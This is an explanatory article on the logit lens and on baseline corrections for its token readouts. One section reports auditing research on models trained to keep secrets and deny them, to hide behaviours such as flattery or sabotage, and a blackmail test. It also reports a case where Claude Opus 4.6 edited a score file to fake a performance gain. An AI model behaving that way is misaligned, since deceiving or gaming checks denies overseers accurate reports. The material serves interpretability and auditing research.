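# Baseline correction for logit-lens readouts of language models

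## What is a logit lens, and what does its score measure?

A logit lens is a method that converts the numbers inside a language model at an intermediate layer into a score for every word or word-piece in the model's vocabulary. Researchers read the highest-scoring entries as a rough description of what those numbers encode. The method needs no training and takes little more computation than running the model. However, some words score high on nearly any input, so a word may top the list because it usually scores high, not because of what the numbers encode. Baseline correction techniques account for this by measuring the score the lens usually gives each word and comparing the new score with it.

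### From text to a score for every token

A language model takes in text as tokens, the items of a fixed vocabulary: common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 of them. The model starts from one vector per input token and passes it through a stack of layers. At each position an attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block then works on that position alone. Both blocks add their output to the vector:

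h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the attention output and f(l) is the feed-forward output. Researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream, because the blocks add to it rather than overwrite it. In the largest GPT-2 model, a hidden state has 1,600 entries, and 48 layers update it in turn.

The model predicts the next token from the hidden state after the last layer. A final normalisation first brings that vector to a standard scale. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain g and adds a learned bias b:

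LayerNorm(h) = g × (h − mean(h)) / sd(h) + b

Many newer models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean and the bias and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

RMSNorm(h) = g × h / rms(h)

Next comes the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised vector is that token's logit, z. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

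p(token) = exp(z(token)) / sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary

The logit lens runs these same output steps on a hidden state from an earlier layer:

logits = U · norm(h(l))

where norm is the model's own final normalisation. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the formula in this form, with LayerNorm. Other authors write it with no normalisation at all, among them *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods. The difference is not cosmetic. Dividing a vector by a single positive number leaves the order of the tokens alone and changes only how peaked the probabilities are. But the learned gain reweights the entries, which can reorder the list, and the learned bias adds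 a fixed amount to each token's logit on every input.

A readout with invented numbers shows the steps. Suppose hidden states have four entries, the vocabulary has five tokens, and the state at a middle layer is (4, 2, 4, 2). The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, so centring and scaling give (1, −1, 1, −1). With a gain of (1, 1, 2, 1) and a bias of (0, 0, 0, 1), the normalised vector is (1, −1, 2, 0). The row for "coffee" is (0, −1, 1, 0), and its dot product with that vector is 3. The same operation on every row, followed by the softmax and a sort, gives the list:

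| Rank | Token | Row of U | Logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | the | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 0.65 |
| 2 | coffee | (0, −1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.24 |
| 3 | bread | (1, 1, 1, 2) | 2 | 0.09 |
| 4 | purple | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | senate | (0, 1, 0, 1) | −1 | 0.004 |

Most people would skip "the" and notice that "coffee" and "bread" go together. Rai and colleagues describe this kind of reading, in which a researcher sees pancakes, coffee and bread at the top of the list and concludes that the state encodes something about breakfast. They add that such a reading is correlational, so it does not establish that the model uses the breakfast information.

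### What the 2020 post reported

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, an August 2020 post by nostalgebraist on the forum LessWrong. Nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's output step to its intermediate layers and found that the results often made sense. The plots used the centred and scaled states but left out the learned gain and bias. The main test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an earlier layer ranked "oreceptor" first, and later layers moved to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an earlier layer ranked "million" first, and the model's final prediction was a comma, where the text had "billion".

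nostalgebraist described the readout as drifting across layers from nonsense, in some very early layers, to tokens of the right part of speech or register, and then to better candidates. The readout often came close to the model's final output long before the last layer, but not always. In a sentence that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the readout's top token only in the very last layers.

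The logit lens need not work, since a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs. Applying the output step to the intermediate states would then give meaningless results. nostalgebraist's explanation for why it works was that layers which only add to a running vector tend to keep one coordinate system, and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours many small changes over a few big ones. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) later reported that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposed a lens with a trained map for each layer instead.

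In the post, nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because this is one way among others of extracting information, and expected the hidden states to hold further information that scores over tokens cannot show. The post only briefly touches on tokens that the lens shows too readily. nostalgebraist considered whether early layers might hold the model's default expectation of what follows a given token, with no other context. If so, early readouts should look like naive guesses. They often did, but just as often they were oddities such as "Garland".

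### Logit, probability and rank

Researchers read three different quantities off a lens, and the three can move apart.

A logit has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit of 3 means little without the other logits at the same position. Layers also differ in how widely their logits spread, so comparing a logit at layer 10 with one at layer 40 is risky.

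A token's probability also depends on the logits of the rest of the vocabulary. If the logit of "the" in the example rose from 4 to 6, "coffee" would keep its logit of 3 and its second place, but its probability would drop from 0.24 to about 0.05. A researcher who plotted only the probability might conclude that the coffee information had faded. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* calls this probability "latent probability" and tracks it for a chosen token inside models after researchers have edited one of their stored facts.

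Rank gives a token's position when the vocabulary is sorted by logit, but not the size of the gaps between logits. "Coffee" would rank second whether its logit was 2.1 or 3.9. Rank is convenient in a large vocabulary, where a token can be in the top hundred of 50,257 (the top 0.2 per cent) and still have a probability too small to see on a plot. The interactive display in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic paper about a related lens, charts the rank of chosen tokens across layers and positions.

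nostalgebraist plotted logits and ranks, and also the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between each layer's readout and the model's final output. That last measure does bring in a comparison, but it is a comparison with the prediction that the model is about to make. Logit, probability and rank all measure how high a token stands at this layer and position. None of them measures how much higher it stands here than it usually does.

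### High here, or higher than usual?

Word counts have the same problem. Suppose a thousand-word article about brewing contains "the" 60 times and "yeast" 8 times. By raw count, "the" is more prominent. But if English at large also uses "the" 60 times per thousand words, and "yeast" only once per 200,000, then the article uses "the" at the usual rate and "yeast" at 1,600 times the usual rate. The counts for English at large are the reference distribution in this example. For a lens, the reference distribution is the set of scores or probabilities it gives each token on a chosen set of comparison inputs or, more crudely, the tokens' frequencies in a corpus.

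If, on most inputs, the lens gives "the" a logit near 4, "bread" a logit near 2 and "coffee" a logit near −1, then only "coffee" in the five-token list is above its usual level, by four points. The breakfast reading loses half its support because "bread" is no higher than usual. The usual level of "bread" comes from the learned bias, which adds 2 to its logit whatever the hidden state is.

People who skip "the" when reading a list of tokens are correcting for a baseline by eye, because they know that "the" is common. They can't do this for "secretly" or "fake", since nobody knows offhand how high those tokens usually rank at layer 50 of a particular model. nostalgebraist had this problem in an addendum about how well input tokens survive into later layers. Many kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and nostalgebraist concedes that the judgment of what counts as well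 preserved is "a wild guess". A better-grounded observation in the same addendum is that three commas in one passage followed very different paths through the ranks, from which nostalgebraist concluded that the effect depended on context and not only on the token. A reference distribution makes this kind of comparison, between a token and itself in other contexts, systematic.

### What lenses are for, and what a misleading score can cost

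By 2026 researchers were applying the lens to much more than hidden states. Zhang and colleagues describe using it on the outputs of single attention heads, the weights of single neurons, and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a hidden state into many components, with only a few active at once. The main limitation they name is that an intermediate state may not share the output's coordinate system. They also class the evidence as correlational, but they do not list a token's usual level as a limitation.

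Interpreting the score correctly matters most in auditing, where researchers search a model for knowledge or aims that it does not disclose when asked. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to hold a secret and deny it. One kind hinted at a word such as "gold" without ever saying it, and another gave advice that fitted a user of one gender while claiming not to know the user's gender. The researchers then gave the lens's highest-probability tokens to a second, smaller model, which tried to guess the secret. On ordinary chat prompts, the tokens raised its success rate in most settings.

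In a control experiment, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readout from the original model, which had never learned the secret. The tokens mostly gave no benefit and sometimes lowered the success rate, because irrelevant tokens misled the guesser. The lens always produces a list of top tokens, even when there is nothing to find. For sparse-autoencoder features, they multiplied each feature's activation by a term that shrinks when the feature is active across much of the corpus. This method comes from document search and rests on the same reasoning as the yeast example. They described no such discount for the lens tokens.

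The logit lens did less well in a larger test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model by chatting with it, with or without an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs by chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which generated many varied prompts. The logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues read it at layer 50 on 50 generic prompts and kept only the positions where the readout differed enough from the final output. That filter removes lists that merely repeat the coming prediction, but it would not remove a token that tops the list at layer 50 on every prompt. The success rates don't show whether such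 tokens contributed to the poor result.

Developers also use lens readouts on their own released systems. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes results from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which carries a hidden state to the final layer using the average derivative of the later layers. In a staged test that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail an executive, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything. When Anthropic switched off the corresponding patterns, the model did threaten blackmail in some runs. This intervention provides a kind of evidence that a score alone cannot. Anthropic also examined a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code. The readout on an ordinary coding request contained "secretly" and "fraud", and the company found nothing similar when it checked an unmodified model.

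In a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the interpretation depends more on the words in the readout. Asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the score file directly. The false numbers are in the file regardless of the readout, but the inference about motive depends on one token. "Realistic" appeared in the readout over the sentence in which the model decided on the edit, and Anthropic takes this as a likely sign that it intended to make the false data look plausible. That may be right, but it depends on how often "realistic" appears just as high when the same model fills in a file honestly.

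## Why do the same tokens keep appearing at the top?

A token's usual score under the logit lens comes from the learned bias in the final normalisation and from whatever the hidden states at a layer have in common across inputs. Simple algebra separates both from the part of the score that varies with the input.

Let u be the token's row of the unembedding matrix, g and b the gain and bias of the final normalisation, and s the hidden state after centring and scaling. The token's logit is

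z = u · (g × s + b) = u · b + u · (g × s)

The vector g × s changes from input to input, but its average need not be zero. Let m be that average, at one layer, over a large set of inputs. Adding and subtracting m gives

z = u · b + u · m + u · (g × s − m)

The bias term, u · b, is a strictly constant offset. It depends only on the weights, and it is the same at every layer because the lens always applies the same final normalisation. The average term, u · m, is also the same for every input at a given layer, but researchers have to measure it, and its value depends on which inputs they average over. Only the departure term, u · (g × s − m), depends on the state under study, and it averages to zero over the inputs used to compute m.

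For three tokens of the breakfast example, the split looks like this (the bias and average terms add up to the token's usual level):

| Token | Bias term | Average term | Departure term | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| coffee | 0 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| bread | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The logits for "The" and "bread" come entirely from the terms that do not depend on the input. If the bias and average terms were the same for every token in the vocabulary, they would not affect the probabilities, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

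Tokens' baseline logits tend to be unequal because of how models learn. Suppose a model had to make the same prediction at every position in its training text. Under the standard training loss, it would do best by giving each token a probability equal to its share of the text, so its logits would be the logarithms of the token frequencies. A token that makes up 5 per cent of the text would then have a logit 10.8 higher than one that occurs once in a million tokens. Using context greatly improves on this prediction, but higher default logits for common tokens remain a good starting point, and several parts of a network can produce them.

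### The bias in the final normalisation

In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that the normalisation bias b is partly responsible for the preference for frequent tokens in both GPT-2 and BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in masked words. This bias has only as many entries as a hidden state (768 in the smallest GPT-2) and can affect the logits only through the product u · b. The obvious place for such a preference would be a list of numbers, one per vocabulary entry, that the model adds to the logits at the end, but only BERT has one.

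They ran 5,000 sequences of web text through each model, averaged the predicted distributions over all positions, and then did the same with b deleted. The KL divergence between the averaged prediction and the corpus frequencies shows how much the deletion matters. They also calculated the rank correlation between u · b and word frequency, and the perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The results for GPT-2 vary a lot with size:

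| GPT-2 size | KL with b | KL without b | Correlation of u · b with frequency | Perplexity with b | Perplexity without b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

Without b, the models gave rare words more probability and common words less. This ruined the text the small model generated. The shift was small in the two largest models, even though u · b still rises with frequency there. GPT-2 XL's output stays close to the corpus frequencies without b, so most of the frequency information must reach the logits through the hidden state. In BERT, deleting b roughly doubled the divergence, from 0.20 to 0.39 in the base version, and BERT's own per-token list had a much weaker effect than b.

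Fine-tuning also changes the offset. Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers. The correlation between u · b and word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with word frequency in the original training text fell from 0.78 to 0.73. Offsets calculated from the original model would therefore be somewhat wrong for the fine-tuned one.

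All these measurements concern the model's final output, where the hidden state has passed through every layer and training has fitted it and b to each other. The logit lens adds the same b to a state from layer 10, which the model never passes directly to the output. *LogitLens without bias (GPT2)*, a short web note, splits off u · b as above and drops it, arguing that adding a fixed term is "not reasonable" for finding what an intermediate state represents. nostalgebraist's original plots also left out b.

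Dropping the bias b takes one line of code and no comparison inputs, so it is worth trying on a GPT-2 model. But it does not remove the average term, and the figures for GPT-2 large and XL suggest that much of the larger models' preference for common words comes from that term. The argument for dropping b is also weaker at the last layer, where b is part of the model's actual prediction.

### What a vector of zeros decodes to

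Decoding a vector of zeros isolates the bias term. Centring and scaling zeros leaves zeros, so the normalisation returns b, and every token's logit is exactly u · b. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) reports this test for GPT-2 medium. The top tokens were a comma, "the" and "and", and the bottom tokens were "VIDIA", "advertisement" and "Companies".

They needed this comparison because they were decoding gradients, the vectors a training step uses to change a model's weights. They took the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", which the model completes with "Barcelona", and calculated the update that would make it answer "Paris". One weight matrix at layer 14 holds 4,096 neurons, and each neuron receives its own update vector. The largest of these vectors, with norms from about 0.3 to 1.2, decoded to "Paris". The smallest, with norms near 0.001, decoded to a comma, "the" and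 "and", the same three tokens, in the same order, that the zero vector decodes to. Without the comparison, a reader might have concluded that the edit was changing how the model handles function words.

Small vectors behave like zeros because of a constant that LayerNorm uses to avoid dividing by zero. LayerNorm normally brings vectors to a standard size by dividing them by their standard deviation, but it adds this constant to the variance before taking the square root. In GPT-2 the constant is 0.00001. A vector of norm 0.001, spread over the 1,024 entries of a GPT-2 medium state, has a standard deviation of about 0.00003, but LayerNorm divides the vector by roughly 0.003. The result is about a hundredth of the standard size, which is much smaller than the bias LayerNorm then adds.

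When Katz and colleagues normalised the vectors before applying the lens, they saw fewer strings like "VIDIA" and more cells with words related to "Paris" in GPT-2 medium. They were looking at the bottom of the ranking, where these gradients usually put the word that the edit is meant to teach. In GPT-2 XL, for an edit meant to make the model call Pikachu a type of music, "music" appeared in more cells than before. The bias term is still there after normalising, but the rest of the logit becomes large enough to affect the ranking. For a vector that carries no information, normalising would also enlarge noise.

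Ordinary hidden states are much larger than these gradients, so few of them will decode to the zero vector's list outright, but their readouts can still move towards it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2, which add large vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. The added length makes LayerNorm scale down everything else in the state, while b keeps its size. By the formula, the readout of such a state in GPT-2 therefore leans further towards the offset. The shift may be small, since the paper found that these neurons have a large effect on the model's confidence but little on which token it predicts.

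### Models with no bias to remove

In models that use RMSNorm, which has no b, the bias term is zero, so it gives every token the same logit. Their readouts can still need correction because the average term remains. That term gives some tokens higher logits than others when some entries of the state have similar values on most inputs and their rows align better with those entries.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found outlier dimensions in the last layer of modern models. They gave eight models 50,000 passages from Wikipedia, each 100 words long, and had them predict the first token of the next word. They ranked all last-layer values across passages and dimensions by absolute size, and called a dimension an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1 per cent. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several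 thousand dimensions. The researchers then set the outliers to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the right token and how many different tokens it predicted across all the passages. In a further test, they set every dimension except the outliers to zero.

| Model | Final normalisation has a bias | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model (%) | Accuracy, outliers zeroed (%) | Different tokens, full model | Different tokens, outliers zeroed | Different tokens, outliers only |
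| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 12B | yes | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral 7B | no | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama 3 8B | no | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo 2 13B | no | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | no | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT 13B | yes | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
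| Gemma 2 9B | no | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| StableLM 12B | yes | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

In the first five models, zeroing a few dozen outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 points and made the predictions more varied. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 per cent. When only the outliers were kept, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages, and Llama 3 split most of its predictions between "in", a comma, an opening bracket and "and". Four of these five models have no normalisation bias.

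For baseline correction, it matters whether the outliers push common tokens up all the time or only where a common token belongs. Macocco and colleagues tested this using tokens that each model predicted equally often with and without its outliers. In passages where Pythia predicted one such token, "States", the outliers still added about 5 points to the logit of "the", roughly as much as in passages where "the" was the prediction. Pythia still predicted "States" because the other 5,084 dimensions together gave it a larger advantage over "the". The researchers conclude that outlier dimensions act "like a constant term", which fairly describes u · m. In OLMo 2, the outliers lower the logits of all tokens but lower those of common tokens less, so after the softmax they still raise the probability of common tokens relative to uncommon ones.

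The other three models do not fit the pattern. In OPT and Gemma 2, the outliers' contributions to the logits of the tokens they seem to favour add up to almost nothing, and zeroing the outliers hardly affects accuracy. StableLM loses 19 points of accuracy, but its predictions become less varied rather than more. So outlier dimensions are a common way for a network to build in a preference for frequent words, but not the only one. Pythia's training history also suggests this. After 500 training steps it had a single outlier dimension, yet it already predicted "the", "that" and "and" too often. It did not develop many outliers until around steps 3,000 to 4,000.

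The rows of the output embedding matrix matter as much as the hidden states. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) reports that the logarithm of a token's average output probability varies roughly linearly with its row's position along one direction shared across the vocabulary. Any average hidden state with a positive component along that direction will raise the logits of frequent tokens relative to rare ones, whether or not that component is concentrated in a few extreme dimensions.

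The outlier study's main weakness for lens users is that it covers the last layer, and most last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers. It shows that an RMSNorm model can have a large input-independent part, but not how large that part is at a middle layer or which tokens it favours there. A researcher has to run the lens on many inputs and average the results to find out.

### Frequency shifts that depend on the input

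Only part of the preference for common tokens is fixed. Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, by an amount that depends on the input.

They worked mainly with Pythia 410M, because its training text is public and they could count the tokens. From the counts they built a frequency direction, a list with one number per token:

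v(token) = log p(token) − average of log p over the vocabulary

where p is the token's share of the training text. Adding 0.1 × v to the logits would lift a token by 0.92 relative to one that is 10,000 times rarer. To find neurons that act in this way, they fixed each last-layer neuron at its average activation and recorded the change in the model's loss. They then made the same intervention but restored the logits' original component along v. If the loss changes much less in this version, the neuron was working largely through frequency. Some neurons passed the test, and fixing them at their average also changed how far the model's output lay from the corpus frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons of this type in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B too.

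They connect these neurons to uncertainty. The less confident Pythia 410M was, the closer its output came to the plain frequency distribution. This is sensible when the context gives little information about the next token, but it limits what baseline correction can do. At a position where the model is unusually uncertain, common tokens may score above their own average, and subtracting that average will not remove the excess. A corrected list with "the" near the top may then reflect the state's low confidence rather than its topic.

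When the neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely becomes more active, it unexpectedly moves the model's output closer to the frequency distribution by pushing common tokens down and rare ones up. They explain that the model overpredicts common tokens on average, so suppressing them brings its output closer to the frequencies. The outlier study provides weak evidence for this. It found that the number of times Pythia 12B predicts a token rises faster than the token's frequency, with a slope of 1.35 on logarithmic scales, where 1 would be proportional. But it counted only top predictions, which would lean towards common words even in a perfectly calibrated model. If the explanation is right, a lens applied before the last layer reads the state before this neuron has acted, and may show common tokens higher than the model's own output does.

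### Rare tokens at the top

The uninformative tokens at the top of a raw list are often rare fragments rather than commas and articles, so frequency alone can't explain why they appear there. Another possible reason is the length of the rows. The product u · x equals the length of u times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them, so a token with a long row gets a larger logit than a token with a short row at the same acute angle.

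In GPT-2, long rows tend to belong to rare tokens. *Traveling Words* (2023) lists "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate" among the tokens with the longest vectors in the smallest GPT-2, and "for", "an", "on" and "in" among those with the shortest. *Evade the Trap of Mediocrity* (2022), a paper on text generation, found the same tendency in output embeddings, where log frequency accounted for 83.5 per cent of the variance in the reciprocal of the norm. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) centre GPT-2's rows and rescale them to equal length before using them to interpret attention heads. They found that the rescaling shrinks the rows of less interpretable tokens.

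A long row raises a token's score further when it points the same way as the state and lowers it further when it points the other way. Suppose that, for states unrelated to either token, the departure term follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 for a long-row token and 3 for a short-row token. The term will exceed 10 on about 2.3 per cent of inputs for the long-row token and about 0.04 per cent for the short-row token. If a term above 10 puts a token at the top, the long-row token will appear there about fifty times as often, even though both have the same average. Subtracting each token's average score would correct for a token like "the", which scores high on average, but would not remove this difference in spread.

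The lens multiplies the scaled state by the gain before applying the unembedding matrix, so the relevant length is that of u × g. When *Traveling Words* includes the gain, the ranking changes so that newlines and commas have the smallest norms, and the tokens with the largest norms follow no clear pattern. The link between long rows and rare tokens may therefore be weaker in practice than it appears from the raw norms.

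It also may not hold outside GPT-2. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) treats it as established that frequent tokens have smaller embedding norms. But *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) plots the output embedding norms of OLMo 1B and finds that they rise with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and fall only for the most common tokens. The plot is from early in training, after 20 billion tokens, so the pattern could change later.

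Early layers also produce oddities, such as the "Garland" in nostalgebraist's readouts. Row length may contribute, but the average term could also explain them. Training directly shapes what the last state decodes to, but not what the average state at layer 3 would decode to, because the model never sends that state to the output. That average could lie near the rows of common words or of an arbitrary set of names. One "Garland" in one passage isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A word that ranks equally high at that layer on hundreds of unrelated inputs comes from the average term, while a word whose rank varies with the input comes from the departure term.

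At a given layer of a given model, the raw lens therefore favours some tokens whatever the input, and these are often, but not always, the frequent ones. For example, when Macocco and colleagues kept only OPT's four outlier dimensions, the model predicted "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 Wikipedia passages. "I" is a common English word, but word frequencies in an encyclopedia would not suggest it as the default.

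## How does subtracting a reference distribution correct the score?

Researchers have several ways to measure how far a token's score is from its usual value, and the choice of method can change which token ranks first.

### The formulas

Let z(t) be the logit of token t in the readout under study, and μ(t) the mean of its logits at the same layer over the reference inputs. The simplest correction is a subtraction:

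mean-subtracted score = z(t) − μ(t)

In the three-part split of a logit, μ(t) is the bias term plus the average term, as long as the average term is computed from the same reference inputs. Subtracting μ(t) leaves only the departure term.

The same idea works with probabilities. Let p(t) be the token's probability in the readout and q(t) its mean probability over the reference inputs:

PMI(t) = log p(t) − log q(t) = log( p(t) / q(t) )

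PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, a measure of association long used in text research. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* defines it for a word w and a context c as the logarithm of P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)), which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Since P(w, c) / P(c) is the probability of the word given the context, the fraction equals P(w | c) / P(w), which is the ratio above with the hidden state as the context. Logarithms here are natural unless the text gives bits.

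PMI also removes the bias and average terms, but it subtracts more from tokens whose scores vary a lot. It subtracts the log of the token's mean probability, and that mean depends mostly on the few inputs where the token scored high. If a token's log-probabilities are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the log of its mean probability is σ²/2 higher than the mean of its log-probabilities. PMI therefore lowers the score of a token with σ = 2 by two points more than subtracting the mean log-probability would.

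A cheaper correction needs no comparison inputs at all. It subtracts a fraction α of the log of the token's frequency f(t) in a corpus:

frequency-corrected score = log p(t) − α × log f(t)

With α = 0 this is the raw score, and with α = 1 it is PMI with corpus frequencies in place of q(t). The correction removes only the part of a token's usual level that varies with log frequency, which may be less than half of it in GPT-2. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a correlation of 0.656 between log token frequency and the bias term that all inputs share, so a linear fit on log frequency accounts for 43 per cent (0.656²) of the variation in that term.

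The z-score, or standardised score, divides the mean-subtracted logit by σ(t), the standard deviation of the token's logits over the reference inputs:

z-score = (z(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

Subtraction removes the bias and average terms, leaving the departure term, which is then divided by its usual size. Subtraction alone doesn't correct for the large variation in scores of tokens with long rows in the unembedding matrix, but the division does.

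### Four tokens, three rankings

An invented readout with four tokens shows how far the rankings can differ:

| Token | Raw logit | Reference mean | Standard deviation | Mean-subtracted | z-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| of | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.125 |
| Paris | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| zinc | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The raw ranking puts "the" first. This is the token the lens would predict at this layer, so the raw ranking is useful for judging how close the state is to a final answer.

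After subtraction, "Paris" ranks first because its score has risen furthest above its own average. A rise of 3.0 multiplies the token's probability relative to any token that has stayed at its usual level by about 20. The rise is the natural measure for a claim that a state carries more of some content than states normally do.

The z-score ranks "zinc" first. Its logit has risen by only two points, but it normally varies by half a point from input to input, while the logit for "Paris" varies by one and a half. The z-score is useful for finding anomalies because it measures how unusual each token's logit is for that token. A high z-score does not mean that the token matters to the output, and "zinc" has less than a hundredth of the probability of "the".

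PMI falls between subtraction and the z-score. If the logits are normally distributed and the softmax denominator is the same on every input, PMI lowers "Paris" by 1.125 points more than subtraction does and "zinc" by 0.125 more, so both score 1.875.

In one example of the frequency correction, "the" makes up 5 per cent of a corpus, "of" 3 per cent, "Paris" one token in 20,000 and "zinc" one in 500,000. "The" ranks first when α is below 0.22, "Paris" when it is between 0.22 and 1.09, and "zinc" when it is higher. A researcher therefore needs to choose α before looking at the list.

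A z-score of 4 can occur by chance because a lens scores every token in the vocabulary. If all 50,257 GPT-2 tokens had normally distributed logits, an ordinary input would still put about 1,140 tokens above a z-score of 2 and one or two above 4. "Zinc" at 4.0 would then be an unremarkable top token, and "Paris" at 2.0 would rank somewhere below 1,000th. Small reference sets make this worse. With ten reference inputs, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter, and the tokens whose estimates are too small move to the top. Adding a small constant to every σ(t) limits this effect but introduces another parameter to choose.

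### Subtracting the average hidden state

It is tempting to subtract the average hidden state itself, h̄, and apply the lens to what is left. With GPT-2's normalisation this gives

norm(h − h̄) = g × (h − h̄ − mean(h − h̄)) / sd(h − h̄) + b

The lens adds the bias b after the subtraction, so every token keeps its full bias term. "Bread" in the breakfast example would still get its 2 points. If the state equals the average exactly, the lens decodes a vector of zeros, and each token's score is just its bias term. Subtracting the mean logits from this state's logits would instead give every token a score near zero, which is correct for a state with nothing unusual about it.

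The division causes a separate problem, which also affects RMSNorm models even though they have no bias. Normalisation rescales the difference to a standard size, however small it was. A state that barely departs from the average, perhaps only through noise, therefore produces logits as large as those of a state that departs a lot. Mean-subtracted logits still reflect how far the state departs from the average.

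Averaging the normalised states and subtracting that mean after normalisation avoids both problems. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix is linear, so the result equals the mean-subtracted logits exactly. This also saves storage, since the reference for GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries per layer instead of the 50,257 needed for mean logits.

Leaving out the final normalisation also makes the order of operations irrelevant. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) does this for differences between hidden states in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model. Tuomi found the same top five tokens with normalisation, and differences only further down the ranking. But without normalisation, hidden states with larger norms count for more in the average. In Phi-2 at layer 8, the state at the first token of a text has a norm of 941, against about 45 elsewhere, so an average over all positions would lean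 heavily towards that first state.

### Why ratios favour rare tokens

A token's maximum PMI score depends on its reference probability q(t). Since p(t) can't exceed 1, the score can't exceed −log q(t). A token with a mean reference probability of 0.05 can score at most 3.0, even when the lens gives it a probability of 1. A token with a mean of one in a billion can score up to 20.7, and it gains 2.3 points when its lens probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, though both probabilities are negligible. The appendix on PMI shows a mild case of this effect in a small table of Wikipedia counts. "Cherry" occurs near "sugar" 25 times and "strawberry" only 19 times, but "strawberry" scores higher, at 5.5 bits against 3.3, because it is the rarer word in the table.

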